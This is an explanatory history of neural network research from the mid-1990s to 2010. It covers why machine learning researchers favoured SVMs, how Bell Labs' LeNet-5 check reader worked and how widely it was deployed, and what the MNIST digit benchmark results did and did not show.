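# Early neural network successes of the 1990s and 2000s and why most researchers discounted them

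## What did researchers believe about neural networks from the mid-1990s to 2010?

Neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples. They now dominate machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that improve with data, but between about 1995 and 2010 most machine learning researchers thought other methods had overtaken them. During those years, neural networks read the amounts on bank checks, matched or beat rival methods at recognizing handwritten digits, steered vehicles, improved statistical models of language and won handwriting-recognition contests. Few researchers took these results as a sign that neural networks would become dominant, and majority opinion changed only around 2012, when a neural network won a large photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin.

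### The models

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Without this function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the bottom layer holds the brightness of every pixel and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. The top unit with the highest value gives the answer. What the network learns is stored in its weights, which nobody sets by hand.

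Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, so that a training program can adjust all the weights at once. The program starts with small random weights, feeds in a labelled example, and measures the difference between the output and the right answer as a single number, E. It then works backward from the top layer, using the chain rule, to find the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight grew. It moves each weight a small step downhill, w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to more examples. Several people found the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Later critics saw a weakness in the method because the error has many valleys, which makes the problem non-convex, and a procedure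 that only moves downhill may stop in a valley that is not the deepest.

The multilayer perceptron, the most basic kind of neural network, connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. It has no information about which pixels are neighbors. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt pointed out in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining the network gives identical results.

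A convolutional network is designed to process neighboring pixels together. It applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, so a stroke detector that is useful in one corner also works in the others. The network that Simard and his co-authors built for digits had five filters in its first layer, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. After training, these looked like detectors of edges, ink and intersections. A second layer combined them into fifty coarser features, which a small multilayer perceptron used to classify the digit. Sharing weights across positions greatly reduces the number needed. Leaving aside constant terms, the five filters need 125 weights, while a layer of 800 units fully connected to the same 29-by-29 image would need more than 670,000.

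Recurrent networks process sequences, such as speech or pen strokes, one step at a time. The activity of the hidden units at each step becomes part of the input at the next, so early inputs can influence late outputs. Training sends the error signal back through all the steps, and over a long sequence it tends to fade before it reaches the beginning. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gated memory cells that can carry information over long sequences.

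Many researchers came to prefer the support vector machine (SVM), which treats each training example as a point in space and looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin, meaning the largest gap to the nearest points on either side. When a flat boundary doesn't work, an SVM can use a kernel, a fixed function K that scores how similar two inputs are. This amounts to drawing a flat boundary in a space with many more dimensions. The sign of Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b then gives the class of a new input x. The sum is a weighted vote among the training examples xᵢ that lie at or near the boundary, where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of each example. Training only has to find the weights αᵢ and the offset b. This search is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, so any competent solver reaches the same lowest value. But because K is fixed, an SVM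 does not learn its own features, and neither does any other kernel machine, as methods that compare inputs through a fixed similarity function are called. Engineers who worked on images or sound therefore usually designed the features, or measurements of the input, by hand.

### The turn away

Researchers had already rejected neural networks once. Olazaran-Rodriguez (1991), in *Historical sociology of neural network research*, described a controversy that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. The rejection followed a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights. Backpropagation through several layers later removed those limits. By the late 1980s the field had its own conferences, professional society and journals, which McCain (2005) dates from about 1984.

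Opinion of neural networks was still good in the mid-1990s. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recalls profiling the artificial intelligence (AI) group at Manchester University as a student in 1994. The group's professor thought AI research was mostly "thrashing around" and named perhaps three isolated successes, of which neural networks were the most recent. A year later, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which became standard for undergraduates, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. So the consensus against neural networks was not in place by 1995, at least not everywhere. It hardened over the next five years or so.

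Simard and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who were still building neural networks, opened their 2003 paper by saying that these networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had fallen out of favor in research during the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for SVMs, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), and variational methods (which approximate probability calculations too hard to do exactly).

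The remark should be read with some caution because it is second hand, was made three years after the event, gives no figures, and comes from people who were arguing that their colleagues had undervalued neural networks. A negative correlation also does not have to mean prejudice. If the strongest researchers had already moved to other methods, the neural network submissions may have been weaker on average. Either way, reviewers tended to prefer papers on other methods.

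According to Hinton, who stayed with neural networks throughout, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s because it seemed unable to make good use of several layers. Convolutional networks were an acknowledged exception, while recurrent networks, potentially the most exciting case, were the biggest disappointment. SVMs worked well, took less expertise to run, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. Hinton now thinks this explanation for backpropagation's failures was largely wrong. He blames computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights so small that the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. His account has the benefit of hindsight and comes from the side that prevailed, and it doesn't settle whether the doubters reasoned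 badly from the evidence they had.

A bet from 1995 shows what two researchers believed before anyone knew the outcome. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theoretical understanding of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks at all. Both men were wrong. Jackel took for granted that big networks already worked and that nobody could yet explain why, and researchers who wanted guarantees saw the lack of an explanation as a real defect.

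Accounts of how neural network researchers were treated come mostly from interviews. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes 1995 to 2007 as a period when institutional support was very rare and conferences refused neural network papers. A computer vision researcher interviewed for it said that anyone who admitted to making a neural network "couldn't publish a paper", and that this lasted until 2010. He also remembered that when Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs, visited a laboratory, his hosts had to make an effort to find him company for meals. Critics repeatedly objected that neural networks were not convex. In 2007, after NIPS refused their papers, the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio held an offshoot meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

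These stories have probably been exaggerated in the retelling. Cardon and colleagues drew on three anonymous interviews with French researchers who had taken part in the revival, and at least two were recorded in 2018, long after it had succeeded. The claim about publishing is literally false, since Simard and colleagues published a neural network paper in 2003, though at a document analysis conference rather than at NIPS. The interviews are still evidence that choosing neural networks was a professional disadvantage.

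### What the counts show

Attempts to measure the decline consistently show one, but its size is uncertain. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) sorted the abstracts of papers from 32 machine learning conferences and journals into topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and tracked each topic's share of the literature by year. In 1987, the first year covered, the three largest topics were planning and reasoning and two topics about neural networks. All three lost share after 2000, while the SVM had been spreading since the mid-1990s. However, the paper shows the shares only as bars in a chart, and the pool of papers also changed. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and a considerable batch of papers from a web conference entered the data in 2001, so part of the fall comes from the added papers diluting the older topics' shares.

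Derman and Le Pennec (2017), in *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors*, grouped some 5,800 NIPS papers from 1987 to 2015 by how often they used 300 common words. The group on classification and SVMs peaked in the late 1990s, and the group on Bayesian inference grew throughout. The group on neural network architecture declined steadily up to 2015, even though neural networks had plainly returned by then. The method must therefore be tracking vocabulary as much as subject, and Derman and Le Pennec suggest this too, noting that the terms used in writing about neural networks changed after 2011. Their chart also complicates the usual account in which SVMs displaced neural networks for a decade, because SVMs peaked early at NIPS while Bayesian methods kept growing.

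Other fields took up the SVM later and kept using it longer. In *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network Based on Full-text* (2026), an analysis of computational linguistics papers, the SVM first appears in 2000, applied to a single task. By 2004 it was the most influential algorithm in the literature, used for parsing, sentiment classification, summarization and many other tasks. Its influence fell sharply only after 2015, when it was used mainly as a baseline for deep learning systems. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) ranks terms in about 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016 and includes both SVMs and neural networks. Of its entries, only the SVM also appears in a list of the top ten data mining algorithms based on a 2007 survey of specialists, which means the specialists' list left out neural networks. Data mining is a narrower subject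 than machine learning, so the omission is only weak evidence of expert opinion about neural networks.

The decline is now widely accepted. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025), for example, takes it as a starting point and calls it "generally well understood", but that is not independent evidence for it.

In the mid-1990s, just as their lean years were supposed to begin, neural networks pulled clearly ahead of symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that reason with explicit rules, in citations. Cardon and colleagues compared the citation records of about 106,000 publications that used neural network terms and about 65,500 on symbolic AI, using Web of Science, a database that covers the sciences as a whole. The comparison leaves out SVMs and includes users of neural networks in every discipline. Neural networks could therefore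 lose standing among machine learning specialists while gaining on symbolic AI, which was collapsing for reasons of its own.

### Who the mainstream was

Two communities had rejected neural networks, at different times and for different reasons. The first was artificial intelligence proper, which Haigh in Communications of the ACM describes as an elite centered on MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It worked with symbols and logic, and its textbooks no longer discussed neural networks by the time AI entered ordinary computer science teaching in the 1980s. This community also went through a slump, which historians call the AI winter. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and the market for expert systems collapsed. These were programs built from rules that human specialists supplied, and the AI winter was mainly a crisis of this rule-based approach.

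The second community was machine learning, whose opinion matters most for the years after 1995. Its members published at NIPS and in the new journals, and they cared about optimization and probability. Neural network researchers had been among its founders, so its loss of interest hurt more. Computer vision researchers, who had their own conferences and hand-designed features, were at least as skeptical. Only a handful of groups remained, led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. According to Cardon and colleagues, the first three relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research for support.

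Outside these circles, psychologists still used neural networks as models of the mind, and companies used them to detect credit card fraud. The networks were most established in document analysis, which involves getting computers to read scanned pages, forms and handwriting. Simard and colleagues could point to other groups whose neural networks still gave state-of-the-art results there. But they wrote that even in this field, engineers had been slow to adopt convolutional networks because they were hard to program, and research had slowed because people believed that training took "arcane black magic". Early SVMs also spread slowly at first, because training one meant solving a difficult quadratic programming problem. Good software could hide this difficulty from SVM users, but neural network users still had to choose the number of layers, the step size and the starting weights.

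Mainstream researchers passed over a number of neural network successes from the late 1980s to 2010, and the sequence ended with the ImageNet contest of 2012. Several of these successes involved MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The error rate on MNIST is the share of test images that a system gets wrong.

| Date | Success |
|---|---|
| 1989 | A network from LeCun's group at Bell Labs reads handwritten zip-code digits from the US mail |
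| From 1989 | ALVINN, a small network at Carnegie Mellon University, steers a van from camera images |
| 1990s | Hybrid speech recognizers use neural networks to estimate which speech sound is present |
| 1996 | NCR builds Bell Labs digit recognition into its commercial check-reading machines |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a convolutional network, reaches an error rate of 0.8% on MNIST |
| 2003 | Bengio and colleagues use a neural network to predict the next word in a text |
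| 2003 | The convolutional network of Simard and colleagues reaches 0.4% on MNIST, the best result they knew of |
| 2009 | LSTM networks win handwriting recognition contests |
| 2009 | Hinton and two students, working with Microsoft, match an established speech transcription system within months |
| 2010 | A plain multilayer perceptron trained on a graphics card sets a new record on MNIST |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, wins the ImageNet photograph contest by a wide margin |

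## How did neural networks come to read bank checks?

The check readers grew out of work on the US mail. In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs were trying to read handwritten zip codes, using digits that the Postal Service and its contractors had collected from real envelopes. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a first reader that combined classical techniques with neural network methods. The researchers had chosen the weights of its early layers by hand.

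Yann LeCun joined the group in 1988 and within months had a network in which backpropagation set every weight. Andrej Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, a blog post written 33 years later, called the group's first paper on it the earliest real-world application, to his knowledge, of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, presented an improved version at the 1989 NIPS conference. (LeCun still wrote his name as two words.)

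Their data came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. It included 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing, plus some printed ones. Contractors had already found each zip code and cut it into digits. The network took an image of 16 by 16 pixels and passed it through two rounds of learned filters, each followed by a layer that averaged neighboring values. It had 98,442 connections, but many shared weights, so training had to set only 2,578 numbers. Training took three days on a workstation.

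The network misread 3.4% of the test set. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for those alone was between 4% and 5%. LeCun's group thought users would care more about how many digits the network had to reject to bring its error rate on the rest down to 1%. For handwritten digits, it had to reject 9%. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College give 12% for the first version, which had about four times as many free parameters. The 9% is slightly optimistic because the group chose the rejection cutoffs using the test digits.

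About half of the mistakes came from digits that the contractors' software had separated badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels, so the network was no longer the weakest part of the system. The digits on a check are not separated in advance, so a check-reading system had to solve separating and reading them as a single problem.

### LeNet-5

The check reader's central network was LeNet-5, a larger relative of the zip-code network. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the digit version layer by layer.

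| Layer | What it does | Output | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Holds the image of one character | 32 × 32 pixels | none |
| C1 | Applies six filters, each 5 × 5 | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| S2 | Averages blocks of 2 × 2 | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 |
| C3 | Applies 5 × 5 filters to chosen groups of S2 maps | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | Averages blocks of 2 × 2 | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 |
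| C5 | Connects each unit to all of S4 | 120 units | 48,120 |
| F6 | Connects each unit to all of C5 | 84 units | 10,164 |
| Output | Compares F6 with a stored pattern for each character | 10 units | fixed by hand at first |

The network has 60,000 parameters. Weight sharing keeps the total small. For example, C1 has 122,304 connections but only 156 free parameters, 26 for each of its six filters. Nearly all the parameters are in C5 and F6, which do not share weights.

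Checks contain dollar signs, asterisks and stray letters as well as digits, so the network for checks had to distinguish all 95 printable characters. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, a 1997 conference paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a version with about 90,000 free parameters and 401,000 connections. It was larger than the digit version because its F6 layer had 336 units with 121 parameters each, or 40,656 in total, compared with 10,164 in the digit version's F6 layer. Later descriptions of the check reader give 60,000 parameters, so the group may have used more than one version.

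Each unit in LeNet-5's output layer stores a stylized picture of one character on a 7 by 12 grid, which is why F6 has 84 units in the digit version. The unit computes the distance between the activity in F6 and its picture, so a low number means a good match. Characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, have similar pictures and tend to get similar scores. LeNet-5 can therefore leave such cases open for a later stage to resolve using the expected format of an amount.

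### From the image of a check to an amount

A check states its amount in both numerals and words, and the Bell Labs system read only the numerals. On personal checks, these are easy to find but hard to read. Business checks are mostly machine-printed, so the numerals are easy to read, but the amount is hard to find because layouts vary and it has to be told apart from dates, check numbers and phrases like "not to exceed $10,000". Often the only way to identify the amount is to read every string.

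The designers had the system put off every decision until the end. Each stage passes all the plausible possibilities to the next, with smaller penalties for likelier ones. The possibilities form a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which every route from start to finish is one complete interpretation of the check. LeCun's group used the term graph transformer for a module that takes in one such graph and produces another. A graph transformer network is a chain of these modules that backpropagation can train as a whole.

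The first module uses ordinary image analysis of features such as ink density and the outlines of connected marks to find rectangles that might contain the amount. It gives each rectangle a penalty based on its position, size and shape.

A second module cuts each rectangle into pieces of ink. One technique, called "hit and deflect", can separate two zeros that touch. The program draws a line down from the top of the field, and when the line meets ink, it follows the contour until it gets stuck, then cuts straight through. The module makes extra cuts, so a piece may be a whole character or only part of one, and it lists every way of grouping neighboring pieces into characters.

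LeNet-5 then scores every candidate group against the 95 characters and a "rubbish" class for things that are not characters, so each arrow in the graph becomes 96. Next, a grammar, itself a graph of all well-formed amounts, removes every path that doesn't spell one. Finally, the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a graph, picks the interpretation with the lowest total penalty.

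Suppose someone has written 45, a whole number of dollars, and has added the top bar of the 5 as a separate stroke. The segmenter finds three pieces of ink: the 4, the body of the 5 and the bar. It can join the last two pieces or treat them as separate characters. With invented penalties, three of the readings might look like this:

| Grouping of the ink | Reading | Total penalty | Valid amount? |
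|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then body and bar together | 4S | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | No |
| 4, then body and bar together | 45 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | Yes |
| 4, then body, then bar | 431 | 0.2 + 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.2 | Yes |

The letter S matches the shape best, but no amount contains an S, so the grammar rules out that reading. Of the two remaining readings, 45 has the lower total penalty, and choosing it also determines how to divide the ink into characters. Adding the penalties makes sense because they behave like negative logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is like multiplying the probabilities.

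The system also has to identify checks that it can't read reliably. A total penalty of 0.5 means little by itself, since clear and smudged checks produce totals on different scales, so the program compares the best reading with its rivals. It divides e^(−penalty) for the best reading by the sum of e^(−penalty) over all valid readings. Here that gives e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2.2)), or about 0.85. If 431 had a penalty of 0.7 instead of 2.2, the result would have been 0.55, and with a sensible cutoff the program would send the check to a human operator.

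Training adjusts the weights to raise the same ratio for the correct amount. Because every penalty depends smoothly on the weights, backpropagation can carry the error back through the graphs to LeNet-5 and the stages before it. In principle, the whole check reader can learn from check images labelled only with their amounts, without anyone marking where one digit ends and the next begins.

### What the check reader achieved

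Banks considered a check reader worth buying if it could read at least half of the checks with an error rate below 1%, leaving the rest to people. In 1997 Le Cun and colleagues reported 50% read correctly, 49% rejected and 1% wrong on a natural mixture of business and personal checks. They counted this as above the threshold, though the figures only about equal it. A year later they described the system as one of the first to reach the threshold.

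On machine-printed business checks it did much better. Of 646 such checks, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The group's previous system had read 68%, rejected 31% and also got 1% wrong. For a bank the gain lay in the rejected pile, which shrank from about 200 checks to about 110 with no visible rise in errors. (One percent of 646 is six or seven checks, so a small change in the error rate would not have shown up.)

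This comparison provides little evidence of how neural networks performed against other methods. LeCun and colleagues credited the improvement partly to a "bigger" network trained on more data, which suggests that the older system already contained a smaller one. They also credited the new design, which made better use of the grammar and made heuristics, or rules of thumb, easier to test and adjust. They did not measure how much each cause contributed.

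In 1995, systems integrators, the firms that assemble check-reading equipment for banks, tested several commercial readers and found the Bell Labs reader superior. This is the most relevant evidence because people outside Bell Labs ran the test, but the published accounts give neither the scores nor the names of the competing products. NCR, a maker of bank machinery that AT&T then owned, built the reader into its check-processing line, and banks began using it in June 1996.

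### How many checks?

The volume of checks is less certain than the accuracy. In 1997 LeCun and his co-authors wrote that the system was reading millions of checks a month. In the 1998 paper they wrote "per day" in the abstract and results but "per month" in the introduction. In 2005 Bottou and Le Cun again gave the figure as millions a month, in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*. The monthly figure is safer, because a mistake in the 1998 paper seems likelier than a thirtyfold rise that the system's own developers had forgotten seven years later.

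People now usually repeat a larger claim, that the system read 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States. LeCun wrote in *Biographical Sketch*, a page on his website, that his technology was reading that share in the early 2000s. He gave no source, and he put a warning about bragging at the top of the page. Active Archives gives "over 10%" in a passage it credits to Wikipedia, and Fortune (2025) repeated the 10% to 20% figure, also without a source.

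Americans wrote roughly 40 billion checks a year around 2000, by Federal Reserve estimates. A tenth of that is about 11 million checks a day. Several million a month would be well under 1% of the total, and even five million a day would be less than 5%. The claim could still be true, since it concerns somewhat later years and NCR may have sold many more machines by then. But it rests on LeCun's word, and the figures in papers from the period are far lower.

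### Why deployment persuaded few people

Even at the lower figure, a neural network was in commercial use at a scale that few research systems of the 1990s reached. Few researchers outside document analysis changed their minds about neural networks as a result, and some of their reasons were reasonable.

Skeptical academics in 1997 had no way to check the result. The group trained LeNet-5 on 500,000 images of characters and then on characters cut from real checks, which carry names and account numbers and could hardly be shared among universities. No scores were published for the independent test. This lack of outside verification is partly why the public MNIST benchmark mattered so much in the arguments that followed.

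It was also hard to tell how much of the check reader's success came from its neural network. LeCun and his co-authors wanted to show that pattern recognition works better with more learning and fewer hand-designed heuristics, but the check reader was awkward evidence for this. According to Bottou and Le Cun, the team copied the field locator and the segmenter from an earlier, hand-tuned reader. They presented this as a strength, since the design could incorporate heuristics that already worked. Someone who doubted neural networks could just as easily see a good engineering product with a neural network as one component.

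Training the whole system at once was the most original idea in the work, but it mattered little for checks. LeCun and colleagues had only a few thousand check images for this step, so they adjusted just the last layer of the network and some scaling factors for the grammar. They called the importance of this training "only minor" because it changed only a small subset of the parameters. It helped more in the same paper's program for reading words written with a pen on a screen, where training all the modules together cut the share of misread words from 4.6% to 3.2%, using a dictionary of about 25,000 words. But that was a laboratory test on 881 words, and people heard about the system in the banks instead.

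The task was also narrow. The Bell Labs group chose digits in 1989 because they were a relatively simple vision problem, with ink that stands out from the paper and only ten possible answers. By 1998, according to the group, a large proportion of commercial character readers used some kind of neural network. A network that read checks was therefore a good example of what specialists already expected, and it gave researchers who worked on photographs or speech no strong reason to switch to neural networks.

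AT&T's breakup separated the people who had worked on the check reader. In an interview for *Heroes of Deep Learning*, LeCun recalled that the team was celebrating the system's deployment at a restaurant on the day in 1995 when AT&T announced that it would split up. That doesn't quite fit the published deployment date of June 1996, unless the party was for an earlier installation. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to the new company Lucent, and the product group went with NCR. The patent on convolutional networks also went to NCR, although LeCun says that nobody there really knew what a convolutional network was. He also remembered cash machines that read deposited checks, but could not recall which bank had them.

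Other laboratories could not easily continue Bell Labs' work. LeCun and Léon Bottou had spent about a year and a half writing their own neural network software, including a programming-language interpreter to control it, at a time when research groups rarely used the same machines. LeCun moved on to compressing scanned documents, and he says in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that he did not work on neural networks between 1996 and 2002. The lack of public evidence would have held the check reader back even if AT&T had not been broken up, but the breakup scattered the people best placed to supply that evidence.

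### Two other products

Apple's Newton, a handheld computer with a pen instead of a keyboard, went on sale in 1993 with a handwriting recognizer licensed from the company ParaGraph. Its mistakes were widely mocked. Apple's researchers then wrote a replacement for hand-printed letters, released with the second version of the Newton's operating system. Like the check reader, it proposed several ways of dividing the pen strokes into characters, scored each candidate with a neural network, and ran a search that used the scores and dictionaries to choose a reading. The new recognizer was far better, but the Newton already had a reputation for misreading handwriting, and Apple dropped the product in 1998.

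Card-fraud detection was a bigger commercial success than check reading and even less visible. HNC Software, a San Diego company, introduced its Falcon system in 1992, and large card issuers adopted it over the following years. Falcon's neural network uses measurements of a transaction and of the cardholder's recent spending to score how suspicious the transaction looks. The bank decides what score should trigger a phone call or a refusal, much as it decides which checks to send to an operator. HNC had good reason to hide the details from competitors and thieves. Because engineers designed the measurements, Falcon's success was also not evidence that a network can learn its own features from raw data, as LeNet-5 did from pixels.

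## What did the scores on handwritten digits prove?

Researchers outside Bell Labs could not check how well the bank reader worked, but anyone could download MNIST and try to beat the laboratory's scores on it. *The MNIST Database* describes how LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made the dataset. LeCun worked on neural networks and the other two on SVMs, so the benchmark that people later used to compare the two methods came from researchers from both fields.

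The digits came from two collections at NIST, the US standards agency, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST meant researchers to train on the employees' digits and test on the students', but the employees wrote much more neatly, so scores would have depended on which collection was used for training. LeCun and his colleagues mixed the two so that each supplied half of the training set and half of the test set, and no writer appeared in both sets. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centered it in an image of 28 by 28. They prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

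### The scores

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues published a comparison of many methods on MNIST. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels got 12% of the test digits wrong. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new image the label of the training images most similar to it, got 5.0% wrong, and a multilayer perceptron with 300 hidden units got 4.7% wrong. The best systems made far fewer errors than these and had similar scores. The table gives their scores and the main later ones up to 2009.

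| Date | System | Treatment of the images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | SVM | None | 1.4% |
| 1998 | SVM, from Cortes and Vapnik | None, or slant removed (accounts differ) | 1.1% |
| 1998 | Virtual SVM | Shifted copies | 1.0% |
| 1998 | Virtual SVM with a different kernel | Shifted copies | 0.8% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | None | 0.95% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Deformed training images | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Boosted LeNet-4 | Deformed training images | 0.7% |
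| 2002 | Virtual SVM, from DeCoste and Schölkopf | Slant removed, more shifted copies | 0.56% |
| 2003 | SVM, from Hitachi | Preprocessing | 0.42% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, from Simard and colleagues | Elastic deformation | 0.4% |
| 2004 | Nearest neighbor with flexible matching | Local shifts allowed when comparing images | 0.54% |
| 2006 | Convolutional network trained first without labels | Elastic deformation | 0.39% |
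| 2009 | Convolutional network trained first without labels | None | 0.53% |

LeNet-4 was a smaller relative of LeNet-5, with about 17,000 free parameters. Boosting combined three copies of it. The first copy trained in the usual way, the second on digits chosen so that the first got half of them wrong, and the third on digits where the first two disagreed. The system added the three outputs.

LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in their error rates at about 0.1%, or ten images. The boosted network's lead over the best SVM of 1998 was no larger than that, and LeNet-5 and the SVM had the same score.

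### How the SVMs got below 1%

Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, started with a polynomial kernel. It compares two images by multiplying each pixel of one by the same pixel of the other, adding up the products and raising the sum to a power:

K(x, y) = (x·y)⁵

A toy case with two pixels and a power of two shows what the kernel accomplishes:

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²

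The right-hand side also equals the result of describing each image by three numbers, x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂², then multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The middle number is large only when both pixels contain ink, so the kernel takes account of pairs of pixels without anyone listing them. With a power of five and 784 pixels, it takes account of about 2.5 trillion products of five pixels, using 784 multiplications and a few more to raise the sum to the fifth power.

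The kernel treats all these combinations alike, whether the pixels are neighbors or in opposite corners. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave each value of K unchanged, and the SVM would give the same answers.

Burges and Schölkopf trained ten such SVMs, one to separate each digit from the other nine, and together these got 1.4% of the test digits wrong. To do better they had to give the machines some information about images. The obvious way is to add shifted copies of all the training digits, since a 3 moved one pixel to the left is still a 3, but this makes training much slower. They used a shortcut that depends on a special property of SVMs. The boundary rests only on the support vectors, the training examples at or near it, and if every other example disappeared, retraining would produce the same boundary. The virtual support vector method therefore has three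 steps:

1. Train an SVM in the ordinary way and keep its support vectors.
2. Make copies of these, shifted by one pixel up, down, left and right.
3. Train a second SVM on the shifted copies alone, without the originals.

The error rate fell to 1.0%, with fewer mistakes on every digit except 4, which had as many as before. Burges and Schölkopf still wrote of the two best convolutional networks, "Clearly SVMs are not in this league yet", but added that a different kernel had since reduced the SVMs' error rate to 0.8%.

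Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf extended the method in 2002. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, explains that they used each support vector in 13 positions, including the original, with shifts of up to two pixels. Before this, they straightened slanted digits. Their SVM misclassified 56 of the 10,000 test digits.

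### Elastic deformation

Simard and colleagues had a more ambitious idea about which changes leave a digit the same. They supposed that handwriting varies partly because the muscles of the hand oscillate in ways the writer does not control, with inertia smoothing out the result. Their program imitated this with four steps:

1. Draw two random numbers between −1 and +1 for every pixel, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical one. Used as they are, these would scatter the digit into noise.
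2. Blur the displacements with a bell-shaped average whose standard deviation, σ, is 4 pixels. Neighboring pixels now move in similar directions.
3. Rescale the displacements to a standard overall size, because blurring shrinks them, and multiply by a factor α of 34, which sets how strong the deformation is.
4. For every pixel of the new image, follow its displacement to a point in the old image and copy the shade of gray found there.

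That point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. Suppose the two pixels above it have values 3 and 7, the two below have values 5 and 9, and the point lies three quarters of the way across and halfway down. Three quarters of the way from 3 to 7 is 6, and from 5 to 9 it is 8. Halfway between 6 and 8 is 7, which becomes the new pixel's value. A much larger σ would slide the whole digit to one side, and a much smaller one would break it up.

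The program made a new set of warped digits for every pass through the training data. Keysers estimated that this produced about a thousand versions of each original. Simard and colleagues chose their settings using 10,000 digits held back from the training set, so they could not be accused of tuning on the test set.

| Network | No deformation | Shifts, rotations and skews | Elastic deformation |
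|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

With elastic deformation of the training images, the multilayer perceptron matched the boosted convolutional network of 1998. Nothing in the perceptron's design distinguishes neighboring pixels from distant ones, but it learned the relevant information from the deformed images. Deforming the images lowered its error rate by 0.9 percentage points, and switching to a convolutional network lowered the error rate by another 0.3.

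Without any deformation, the perceptron's error rate was 1.6%, compared with the 4.5% that LeCun's group had reported in 1998 for a similar network with 1,000 hidden units. Simard and his co-authors suggested that such gains came from hardware roughly 30 times faster and a different measure of error during training. If they were right, the scores of the 1990s understated what an ordinary network could do.

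### Why the near tie looked like proof

The 1998 paper contained the best argument for doubting neural networks. LeCun and colleagues called the SVM's accuracy "most remarkable" because the method had no built-in knowledge about images and would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way. Convolutional networks were supposed to be better because their design uses the arrangement of the pixels. The SVM came within half a percentage point of them without using it, so a skeptic could conclude that reading digits hardly tested that advantage, and that a good score on MNIST was no reason to expect much from neural networks on harder images.

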